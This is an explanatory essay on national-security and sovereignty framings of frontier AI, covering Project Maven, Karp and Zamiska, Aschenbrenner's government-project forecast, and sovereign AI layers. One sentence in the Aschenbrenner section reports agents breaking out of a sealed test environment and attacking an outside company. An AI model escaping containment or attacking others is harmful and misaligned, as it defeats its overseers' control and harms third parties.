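# National sovereignty and defence as a framing for frontier AI development and government procurement

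## What national security and sovereignty mean in AI policy

Debates about national security and sovereignty in AI policy concern whom frontier AI should serve and who should control it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies have built their products mainly for consumers and businesses, but some politicians, executives and researchers think the strength of the state should come first. Officials in countries without such a company tend to worry instead that their hospitals and armies may come to rely on a model that a foreign firm or its government can withdraw.

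### Training, running and hosting a model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to turn an input such as a question or a satellite photograph into an output. To train a model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips, often for months, to process an enormous body of text and images and adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. Training and running a model both need compute, meaning chips and data centres, but answering a question with a finished model takes so much less that many countries can run models they could never have trained. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) judge that training at the frontier is out of reach for most countries in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey of what companies sell under the name of sovereignty.

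Most customers never receive the model file. They send questions over the internet to the developer's machines, which send back answers. The developer can therefore update the model, refuse certain requests or close the account. The service is also subject to the law of the developer's home country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to give access to data, even data they store abroad. Researchers at the London think tank Chatham House find that America's allies are increasingly worried about this law.

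The alternative is hosting, which means running the model on machines the customer controls. Cloud companies sell "air-gapped" installations, where the supplier's technology runs inside a secure site with no link to the supplier's network, and local staff with security clearance maintain it. The supplier then has no simple way to switch the system off remotely, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is in practice. The customer still needs the supplier for new versions, and usually cannot inspect or alter the model.

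An open-weight model goes further, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a copy on a ministry's own servers. But the copy does not improve by itself, and the ministry has to find the chips, engineers and judgement to run it well. That takes state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Fully open-source releases add the training data and code, so outsiders can study how the developer made the model.

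A country can host an AI system domestically and still depend on foreign companies and governments for its chips. The American company Nvidia designs most high-performance AI chips, and the US government uses export controls to limit who abroad can obtain the best ones. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of these controls.

### Two words with several meanings

Governments mean different things by "national security". In Chatham House's comparison of national strategies, the American version includes staying ahead of rivals, which makes technological leadership a security goal in itself. The Chinese version centres more on regime stability and control over data. Britain's 2025 defence review is about equipping the armed forces. Some other governments see the threat as partly legal, because American courts and agencies have power over the firms that store their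 records.

"Sovereignty" is at least as broad a term as "national security". Politicians use it for national language models, domestic chip factories, and rules that keep data inside the border. South Korea's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. In June 2025 the country announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI. Britain's AI action plan is more modest and does not aim for the country to own everything. It divides compute into a tier that the state owns or allocates, a tier that is privately owned and located in Britain, and a tier that foreign partners supply.

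A usable definition falls between these. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep running and controlling without another state's permission. How much of it the country must own is disputed. Meinhardt and colleagues call full self-sufficiency practically impossible and conclude that the sovereign AI products on sale usually shift a country's dependence rather than end it. They advise governments to manage dependence and keep their options open. Their institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the four researchers consults for Google, so their advice calls for some caution. Their finding about the products is easier to trust because it does little to help the firms that sell them.

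### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating the following claims as one.

1. AI matters for defence. Armed forces and intelligence services that use it well will gain an important advantage over those that do not.
2. The state should direct the development of AI. Governments should use money, orders and rules to shape what companies build, and not leave this to consumers and businesses.
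3. A country must control the AI it uses. No foreign company or government should be able to switch it off or dictate its uses.

A hypothetical case shows how national security and sovereignty can differ. The defence ministry of a mid-sized country with no leading AI company receives more foreign-language reports than its intelligence analysts can read, and it wants a model to translate them and flag the urgent ones. An American company offers its newest model over a secure connection. The ministry could instead install a somewhat weaker open-weight model on its own on-site servers, or the government could pay a local firm to develop a national model.

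The head of analysis wants the American model because it is the best available, and she believes that AI will determine which intelligence services see an attack coming. Commercial competition produced the model without guidance from any ministry, and she trusts the ally it comes from. She accepts that AI matters for defence, but not that governments need to direct its development or that a country needs to build its own.

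The head of security wants the AI servers in the basement because he cares about control. He would not let a foreign supplier control access to any system in the building, including payroll. He expects the AI's summaries to save some time but change little, because an analyst will have to check them anyway. He has no view on how the state should steer the AI industry.

The economics ministry, which is paying, sends an official who favours the national model, though she doubts it will do much for the army. She mainly wants the state to direct the growth of a domestic industry that can supply schools and clinics, and she would happily let the local firm train and run its model in a rented American data centre.

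The claims support one another only with extra premises. AI's importance for defence justifies the ministry's insisting on control only if the supplier might really cut it off, and if that loss would hurt more than years of work with a weaker model. It justifies state direction of development only if companies would otherwise fail to build what the army needs. Proponents of the security framing, the view that AI is first of all a matter of national security and that policy and funding should reflect this, often assume these premises without arguing for them.

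### From army computers to Project Maven

American computing began largely with government support. The Army paid for ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer, which began operating in late 1945. According to the US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the government provided roughly three-quarters of the field's funding before 1960, mainly because of the Cold War. The government also bought computers. IBM built its 701 machine, the "Defense Calculator", partly because it was assured that the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one. In 1963, federal contracts still funded about 35 per cent of IBM's research and development.

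The internet has a similar origin. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for a network called the ARPANET to link computers at its contractors' sites. The civilian National Science Foundation then took over responsibility for the American internet, according to Merit Network's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), and its first trunk line connected six supercomputer centres in 1985. At first the foundation admitted only universities and government agencies, but it had lifted that limit by 1991. It shut the trunk line down in 1995 because commercial networks had replaced it. Federal agencies also kept funding AI research after firms that had started AI programmes in the 1960s saw how distant the products were and scaled the programmes back. Speech recognition, which ARPA's successor DARPA funded in the early 1970s, came to market in the mid-1990s.

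Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, a company that sells data software to armed forces, see this history as a partnership that Silicon Valley ought to restore. The National Research Council's evidence strongly supports public funding but offers less support for central direction. Early federal support developed agency by agency, without a coherent plan. The council judged that it worked best when it paid for long-term research and large experimental systems that firms had little reason to fund. The council also warned that we cannot tell from history what would have happened without the federal money.

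By the 2010s the positions had reversed, and companies that sold search, advertising and shopping to the public led the field. The Pentagon had to buy what they had developed for other purposes. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran its first big attempt to catch up, said in 2017 that commercial industry had invested $36 billion the year before. He concluded, in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, that the department could assemble a working system only "with commercial partners alongside us".

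Cukor's effort was Project Maven. Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, founded it in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), in which he argued that the military had to adopt AI much faster to keep its advantage over competitors. The project's first task was narrow. It would use software to pick out objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, which had produced more footage than human analysts could handle. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon.

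Google signed a contract for the project that September. Its executives played this down as a $9 million job, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. When employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter that included the line "Google should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018), and several resigned. On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. A week later Google published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said at the same time that work with the military would continue in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October the company also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. According to Fortune (2018),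 Google was unsure that the work would fit the principles and disliked the plan to award the contract to a single company.

The protest affected Google much more than the Pentagon. Maven went on with Palantir and other contractors and became a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget. According to Toh and Ayoub (2026) in *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, the military has used Maven's tools to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Commanders credit the project with greatly shortening the time it takes to find and hit a target. This is probably the best-known evidence that AI matters for defence, but it should be treated with caution because it comes from the people who run the system. Toh and Ayoub object that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

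The companies returned to military work over about eighteen months. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted its ban on military use. It still forbade customers to develop weapons with its tools, but told The Washington Times (2024) that some national security work fitted its mission. In November Meta made an exception to its own policy and opened its downloadable Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors. By the end of that month Fortune (2024) found Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all seeking military customers. Google withdrew its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, two senior Google executives wrote of a global competition in which democracies should lead. By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes on their models.

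OpenAI and Meta made their changes before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his return cannot explain the whole shift. Employees had also lost influence. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but management went ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons for this loss of influence. Layoffs had made staff more cautious, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise, and its rivals had already accepted similar terms.

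### Four positions

Observers draw four different lessons from this history. Advocates of building AI around defence want the needs of the state to shape what companies make, largely through procurement, the rules and contracts by which governments buy goods and services. Advocates of sovereign AI, most of them in countries without a leading company, focus on control and ask what a country must own or host to be safe from losing access. Defenders of market-led development may well agree that armies need AI, but they want governments to buy it from firms that sell mainly to other customers. They also want smaller countries to buy access to the best foreign models. Critics of the security race often think AI matters a great deal for war, and therefore fear a contest in which each state hurries because the others do.

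Four questions divide them:

- Would commercial firms build what armed forces need if the state only shopped for it? Google's exit from Maven suggests that a supplier can walk away. Maven's survival suggests that another will take its place.

- How likely is a cut-off, and how bad would it be? In rough terms, control is worth paying for when the chance of losing access, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the cost of working with a weaker or dearer model in the meantime. Governments disagree about every one of these quantities, and the damage grows as ministries come to rely on AI.

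- Who decides on a use that a government considers lawful and the company considers wrong? In 2018 a company's employees in effect settled the matter for their own firm. An elected government can reply that nobody voted for them.

- Does a state that races become safer? The answer depends on whether its rivals would slow down if it did, and on whether haste makes the models themselves more dangerous to the country that builds them.

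## The case for building AI around defence

Three documents from 2024 and 2025 make most of the case that frontier AI should serve the state first. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Zamiska argue that engineers have a duty to the country that made them rich. Eight months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI whether or not engineers felt such a duty. In the months between, a commission that advises the US Congress called for a new Manhattan Project for AI, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

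### A debt to the nation

Karp and Zamiska begin with the historical ties between American technology and defence. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made the first personal computers possible, also built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, factories in Santa Clara County, in what became Silicon Valley, made all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles, and arms companies still employed thousands of people there into the 1990s. The Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might work together. *America’s Discontent with Democracy* (Dessauer, 2025), a review of their book, adds GPS, search engines and self-driving cars to the technologies that public agencies helped to build.

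The National Research Council's history of federal support bears out the general picture but gives less support to the idea that the debt is a military one. Karp and Zamiska themselves describe a November 1944 letter in which President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime research office, that he wanted the partnership between government and science to continue in peacetime. Roosevelt's reasons included public health, so an engineer could repay the debt by working on vaccines.

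Karp and Zamiska also argue that talent has drifted away from public work. Founders hired large numbers of engineers, they write, "merely to build photo-sharing apps and chat interfaces". They blame this partly on government agencies so dysfunctional that start-ups could not sell to them, and partly on a generation of programmers who have never lived through a war and who learned what to oppose about their country but not what to stand for. In an excerpt for The Free Press, they point to OpenAI's old ban on military use, Google's exit from Project Maven and a 2019 protest by Microsoft employees against a contract for soldiers' headsets. They add that the Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 per cent of its proposed budget.

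Much of this evidence is out of date or supports a different point. The small budget request reflects what the Pentagon planned to buy, so it isn't evidence that engineers refused to sell. Microsoft did not back down over the headsets. OpenAI lifted its ban a year before the book came out, and Google has since returned to military work. The book's scorn for chat interfaces is also hard to reconcile with its description of large language models as a wonder that may come to rival the human mind. ChatGPT was a consumer product, and the Pentagon now buys from the company that made it.

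Karp and Zamiska argue that the work is urgent because adversaries will develop software for the battlefield "whether or not we do". They expect cheap swarms of drones to find and kill targets, and aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become accessories to software. They credit American military supremacy with helping to keep the peace between great powers since 1945, so an America without the best AI weapons would, in their view, lose much of its power to deter. If they are right, an engineer who refuses to build such weapons protects nobody. But the argument holds only if rivals will build these weapons whatever America does. If a large American programme would make China hurry, or an agreement would make it slow down, American choices help to create the threat. In the excerpt, Karp and Zamiska assert that rivals' plans are fixed but give no evidence.

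They conclude that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". The obligation rests partly on gratitude and partly on fairness, since engineers live under American military protection and, in this account, bear none of its costs. But engineers pay taxes, and a person can owe something to a country without owing it to the defence ministry. The idea has still impressed at least one critic of the book. In The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, a blogger who would be "embarrassed" to have published the book describes writing a separate essay on the "unmoored engineer", who feels no tie to the civilisation his fortune depends on.

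Karp and Zamiska want the engineers to build a "new Manhattan Project" for battlefield AI. In a passage that The Nation (2025) quotes in its review, the aim is for the United States and its allies to have "exclusive control" of the best targeting systems, drone swarms and robots. They do not ask the government to own AI companies.

### What markets leave undone

One version of the argument concerns state capacity and does not depend on engineers owing anyone anything. It starts from the observation that companies build what someone will soon pay for. National defence protects people whether or not they pay for it, so private customers will never buy enough of it. Some other engineering takes decades to pay off, or mostly benefits firms that did not fund it. Speech recognition, for example, took some twenty years to get from Pentagon funding to the market.

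Karp and Zamiska write that the market "often fails to deliver what is most needed at the right time". They say medicine and education, as well as weapons, had to wait while investors paid for social media and food delivery. They add, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that a government can lose its legitimacy if it fails to keep its promises to the public. They think money alone would not fix this, and want the state to copy the habits of good software companies, which judge work by its results and give authority to the people closest to a problem.

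The claim that markets fail is hard to sustain for frontier AI in general, because general-purpose models already attract investors without government help. The economic historian Adam Tooze points out, in a 2026 column that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, that research budgets moved from the public to the private sector after the Cold War. The newsletter Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?* describes a partnership between Nvidia and several large financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

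Markets are less reliable at providing some of what the models need around them, such as security. *Situational Awareness*, the series of essays Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, considers a security measure that slows a laboratory's research by 10 per cent. A company that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors, so each company has a reason to do too little. The country would be better off if every laboratory adopted it, because otherwise a foreign state could copy everything they discover. A rule that bound all of them might solve the problem about as well as a Manhattan Project would, and more cheaply.

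### Why Aschenbrenner expects the state to take charge

Aschenbrenner previously worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He mostly predicts what a frightened government will do and does not appeal to engineers' patriotism.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by 2030, and thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could then produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. If AI speeds up research enough, he argues, a lead of one to three years could give as great an advantage. It might let the leader find an enemy's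 nuclear submarines and sabotage its missiles before launch. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War doesn't support the claim about disabling nuclear forces, and he concedes that nobody knows what obstacles would slow such inventions.

He then argues that China could catch up. Its factories can already make chips that he considers good enough for AI, though they cost more for the same performance. In ten years it has added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China lacks the research, but he thinks it can steal that.

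The risk of theft is central to Aschenbrenner's case. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the training. Aschenbrenner worries just as much about "algorithmic secrets", the research ideas that make training more efficient. He reckons that stealing them could help a lagging country as much as having ten times the compute, or more. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, and the companies did almost no background checks. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal an advanced model's weights even after a private crash programme to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could cut the risk to below one in ten. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, and the data centres would have no outside connection and would be guarded like military bases.

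This argument relies heavily on the anonymous estimate, and the government's own record counts against it. Aschenbrenner's examples of state hacking include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also concludes that foreign powers have probably penetrated the laboratories, points out that data centres depend on foreign components and that bringing those supply chains home would take years. A national project that used existing parts might install components sabotaged by China. There may also be a middle way. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and national security leaders, are drawing up a technical plan for this level of protection. If companies can reach it with official help, the risk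 of theft justifies close supervision but not a government-run project.

Aschenbrenner has two further reasons. First, he finds it absurd to let a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Second, developers may need to pause for six months at a critical moment to check that a system is under control. A country two years ahead has time to do that, but a country two months ahead will probably press on.

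He concludes in the chapter *The Project* that "some form" of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He points to the spring of 2020, when American politicians went from playing down Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income on it within weeks. The Manhattan Project was also slow to start. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

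Aschenbrenner does not expect literal nationalisation, though he allows that it could happen. He imagines the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and working for the Pentagon with money from Congress, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds this hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in private enterprise and calls it the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Dubach overstates the prediction but is right about the tension. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and a reader could accept the forecast while dreading the outcome. But he also calls the project the only sane option, and that claim depends on the arguments about theft, command and safety.

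Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. On capabilities, events have since favoured Aschenbrenner. He had expected frightening demonstrations such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for War on the Rocks. The politics have moved much less. He predicted a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. That period is not over, but Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) describes a White House with complete confidence in the technology, and a president who told the United Nations that there was no reason to rein it in.

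### The Commission's recommendation and what became of it

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which monitors the security effects of trade with China and advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved. Congress does not have to follow the USCC's advice. The USCC defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in every area of thought and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

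They named two measures. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a centralised effort led by the state, but the two measures look more like a very large government purchase. Neither covers spying or who would command the result, which were Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a project.

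Congress has not set up the programme, but the administration has adopted the comparison to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November, President Trump ordered an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The Genesis Mission is large for a science programme, but it applies AI to scientific research through the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, and is not an attempt to build AGI under government command. According to Banyan Hill, by September 2026 the department had chosen 278 projects at 342 institutions, and its partners had pledged more than $800 million in computing, models and other support. FedScoop (2026) reported that the mission's director was promising a first working product before the end of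 the year.

The Commission has since turned to other matters. Its 2026 report contains 30 recommendations that concentrate on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia (2026). In an interview relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026), Mike Kuiken, a commissioner in 2024 and now vice chair, called a national data strategy the report's most important recommendation. Jacob Helberg, who was a senior adviser to Karp when he sat on the Commission, is now an under secretary of state. Mother Jones reports that he created Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to control the supply of minerals and other materials for AI, and that he wants to make America "the arsenal of AI".

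### The shared argument in seven premises

Put together, the three documents yield an argument like the following, though none of the writers relies on every step.

1. The American state paid for much of early computing and bought its products. This is a factual claim, and the historical evidence supports it.

2. Companies left to the market will not supply what national security needs. This is factual, and anyone can test it by watching what they build and sell. It holds better for protection against foreign spies than for willingness to take military contracts.

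3. Advanced AI will decide who has military superiority. This is a forecast, which wars can partly test. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast the host, Jon Bateman, described AI helping American forces to strike Iran in 2026 at unprecedented speed and scale, and added that key details remained hidden. Fast strikes against a weaker enemy do not show that AI would decide a war between equals.

4. Rivals will build such AI whatever the United States does. This is factual in form but hard to test, because nobody can observe China facing a more restrained America. The best available evidence is how Beijing reacts when American policy changes.

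5. Companies cannot protect their models from a determined state, and a government project could. Both halves are factual. Mock attacks by intelligence agencies could test them, although the agencies would probably keep the results secret.

6. Engineers owe the nation defence work, and an elected government should command any technology that could decide a war. These are two value judgements. Karp and Zamiska depend on the debt and Aschenbrenner on the need for command.

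7. A crash programme would serve these ends better than ordinary contracts, regulation or an agreement with rivals. This mixes a prediction about how well the government would run the programme with a judgement about which risks to accept.

Someone could accept the first six and still reject the last. The Commission recommended a crash programme without comparing it with the alternatives.

### What reviewers object to

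Sympathetic reviewers of *The Technological Republic* valued it mainly as a diagnosis of a culture, and objections to the book mostly concern its conclusion. Quillette (2025) called it "a searching indictment", and the Kirk Center's review, also titled *The Technological Republic*, used it to argue for teaching civics and the liberal arts. Even *Our Straussian Techocracy*, a hostile essay in Liberties on Silicon Valley's ideas, calls the aim of bringing the Valley's values closer to the country's "admirable".

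One objection is that Palantir profits from the argument. Palantir took over the work when Google left Project Maven, as Fortune (2023) noted while reporting an earlier version of Karp's argument. Unpopular Front, a newsletter whose writer reviewed Karp and Zamiska's book for Bloomberg, treats the book as a sales pitch. Karp and Zamiska are fairly open about the connection, describing Palantir's work as the action and the book as the beginnings of the theory. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they write that the emptiness of modern life "left a lane open" for firms such as theirs to recruit talented people. Tooze sees a precedent in the nuclear arms race, on which the United States spent about $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, by a Brookings estimate. He thinks the contractors did what they could to keep Washington alarmed.

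A conflict of interest does not make a claim false, and Santa Clara County did have missile factories. Part of the advice runs against Palantir's interest because it would bring more rivals into the defence market, although it would also enlarge the budget they all compete for. Readers can reasonably believe the history and be much warier of the argument that national need justifies more spending on defence software.

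Democratic control is the more serious gap. Karp and Zamiska ask engineers to help define what the country is, what it values and what it stands for. Voters and their representatives have a better claim to settle those questions than a software company does. Karp and Zamiska tell people who are uneasy about mixing business with national purpose that "purity comes at a cost". They can also fairly say that an engineer who serves an elected government is more accountable to the public than one who serves advertisers.

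Aschenbrenner takes the problem more seriously, and Gibbons partly agrees with him. She writes that an American president faces impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment and officers who may refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives have no democratic mandate. The argument also appeals to the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) supports public ownership because he does not trust oligarchs with such a weapon.

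But government control does not guarantee democratic control. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials in charge of a new one, and admits that hardly anyone has worked out the rest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) begins to fill that gap with seven safeguards for a government-run programme, including duties to report, procedures for pausing and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone who supports the project because they want accountability needs safeguards like these in place before the secrecy begins.

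The last objection is to the Manhattan Project analogy. The project set out to make one kind of device for one buyer, and a test explosion in New Mexico showed that it had succeeded. AI has many uses and many buyers, and no test would show that the work was finished. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar complaint about the Genesis Mission, which has 26 goals where the Manhattan Project had one. Gibbons adds that the US military guards its warheads so that nobody else can obtain or use one, while AI companies make money by making their models available to as many people as possible.

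Karp and Zamiska can answer part of this objection. An army can specify, test and buy targeting systems and drone swarms, so their version has something like a product and a customer. The objection is harder for the commissioners to answer, because AGI is general by definition. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear physics had civilian uses too, and that Boeing's work on military bombers later led to the 707 airliner. He expects the state to develop the most advanced AI first, and private companies to follow once the danger has passed. But banks and hospitals did not depend on uranium in 1942, while hundreds of millions of people already use AI. A government that put defence first would have to take some of it away from them or let companies keep selling it.

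## The case for sovereign AI in countries without a leading lab

A hospital in Lyon or a bank in Seoul that relies on an American model has to accept what the US government and the companies decide, with no vote on the matter. Governments including those of France and South Korea want their own AI as protection, but they start from far behind. According to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), Europe has no frontier company apart from France's Mistral, whose models trail the American ones. Neuhann's *"Europe 2031" warnt vor KI-Abhängigkeit von den USA* cites a 2025 study that placed about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers in the United States, 15 per cent in China and under 5 per cent in the European Union.

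### How Nvidia spread the term

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did as much as anyone to spread the phrase "sovereign AI" around the world. In November 2023 he told an AI conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He made similar remarks at a summit of governments in Dubai, and Nvidia launched a sovereign AI programme in February 2024.

Nvidia's main product for governments is the "AI factory", a ready-designed data centre with chips, networking and software, which can be running in as little as 90 days. The customer is often a national telecoms company, such as Qatar's Ooredoo, that operates the machines under local law. Nvidia also offers open-weight models, tools for training models on local data, and courses for local engineers. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with AI factories by June 2026, and they cite reports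 that sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. They suggest that Nvidia wants these customers because the big American cloud companies are designing chips that compete with its own.

An AI factory lets a country decide where its data are stored and who runs the machines, but switching chipmakers later can be hard because it can mean rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI also markets a narrower offer as sovereign AI, through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 initiatives by June 2026. The programme adapts ChatGPT to local needs and sometimes helps finance local data centres, but OpenAI keeps the model.

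The wish for sovereign AI predates Nvidia's promotion of it. Germany's 2018 strategy, as Chatham House notes, called for AI made in Germany or at least in Europe, five years before Huang's speech in Paris.

### Five reasons and what each requires

Continuity in a crisis became the most prominent reason for sovereign AI in June 2026, when an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost the use of American digital services after Washington sanctioned him. The Council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely. AI may be different because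 governments have begun to treat it as a strategic asset, and because losing it would do damage well beyond the army if companies had built their work around it.

To keep services running if an AI supplier withdraws, a country needs a substitute that already works. In practice, that means a model on machines the country controls and staff who have practised switching to it. The model can be foreign, and it can be weaker than the one it replaces. Hosting the supplier's service domestically is not enough. The French AI and Digital Council warns that an American service running in data centres on French soil could still be switched off.

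Secrecy is a separate problem, because a foreign court can obtain files from a supplier whose service is never interrupted. The remedies are mostly legal and organisational. In France, the defence group Thales majority-owns a company called S3NS that runs Google's cloud technology, so a French operator, not Google, answers requests for data. Microsoft lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which makes stored files unreadable to Microsoft, though a model generally has to work on the decrypted text. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to challenge in court any order to suspend service in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the companies are still subject to American law. None of these remedies requires a nationally trained model, and a ministry's files are about as safe with an American open-weight model on an isolated server as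 with a national one.

A country can also bargain for better terms if it has something suppliers want or can turn to another supplier. The United Arab Emirates has cheap electricity and has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure. According to Chatham House, it used the rivalry between the United States and China to win OpenAI's first large data-centre project abroad, a deal that also drew it closer to Washington. Europe's leverage comes from its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, which describes this leverage as modest. A European model would strengthen Europe's position only if American negotiators believed Europeans would use it.

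Governments also worry about language and law. American models often do worse in smaller languages, and ministers dislike systems that reflect foreign values. Building a local-language model requires good text and speech data and people who can judge its answers, but not a frontier budget, because most developers adapt an American open-weight model. The appeal to national values needs scrutiny because, as Chatham House points out, governments can also use sovereign AI to automate surveillance and repression.

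The legal worry is a weaker argument for home production than it seems. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of the most advanced models, fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. It can do this without a model of its own. But European law cannot make an American company keep serving Europe if Washington orders it to stop.

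The most ambitious argument is industrial. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, asked a Berlin conference whether Europe would build the engine of the next industrial age or rent it from someone else (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). He fears for manufacturing, robotics and pharmaceuticals, where Europe has been strong. Yet German factories already depend on foreign chips and software, and relying on foreign AI would ruin a manufacturer only if the supplier raised the price sharply or withdrew access.

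Many European firms do not seem to share the minister's urgency. Francesca Musiani of the French research agency CNRS says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most put productivity and competitive performance ahead of full sovereignty. A home industry therefore needs customers as well as engineers, so the French AI and Digital Council wants public bodies to favour European suppliers.

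### The layers of control

Each of these reasons concerns a different part of the system. Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, divides digital sovereignty into eight levels, from raw materials to European law and values. For AI, six layers cover most of the argument. At each layer, governments use "sovereign" in both a modest and a demanding sense.

| Layer | Modest sense | Demanding sense |
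|---|---|---|
| Chips | A local body owns them, whoever made them | Local firms design and manufacture them |
| Electricity and data centres | The buildings stand on home soil | Home users get the computing time, and the power supply is secure |
| Data | Records stay inside the border | Only the owner can unlock them |
| Models | Local staff run and adapt a foreign model | A home developer trains one from scratch |
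| Skilled staff | Residents operate the system | Researchers at home can build its successor |
| Jurisdiction | A foreign supplier promises to resist foreign orders | No supplier answers to a foreign court |

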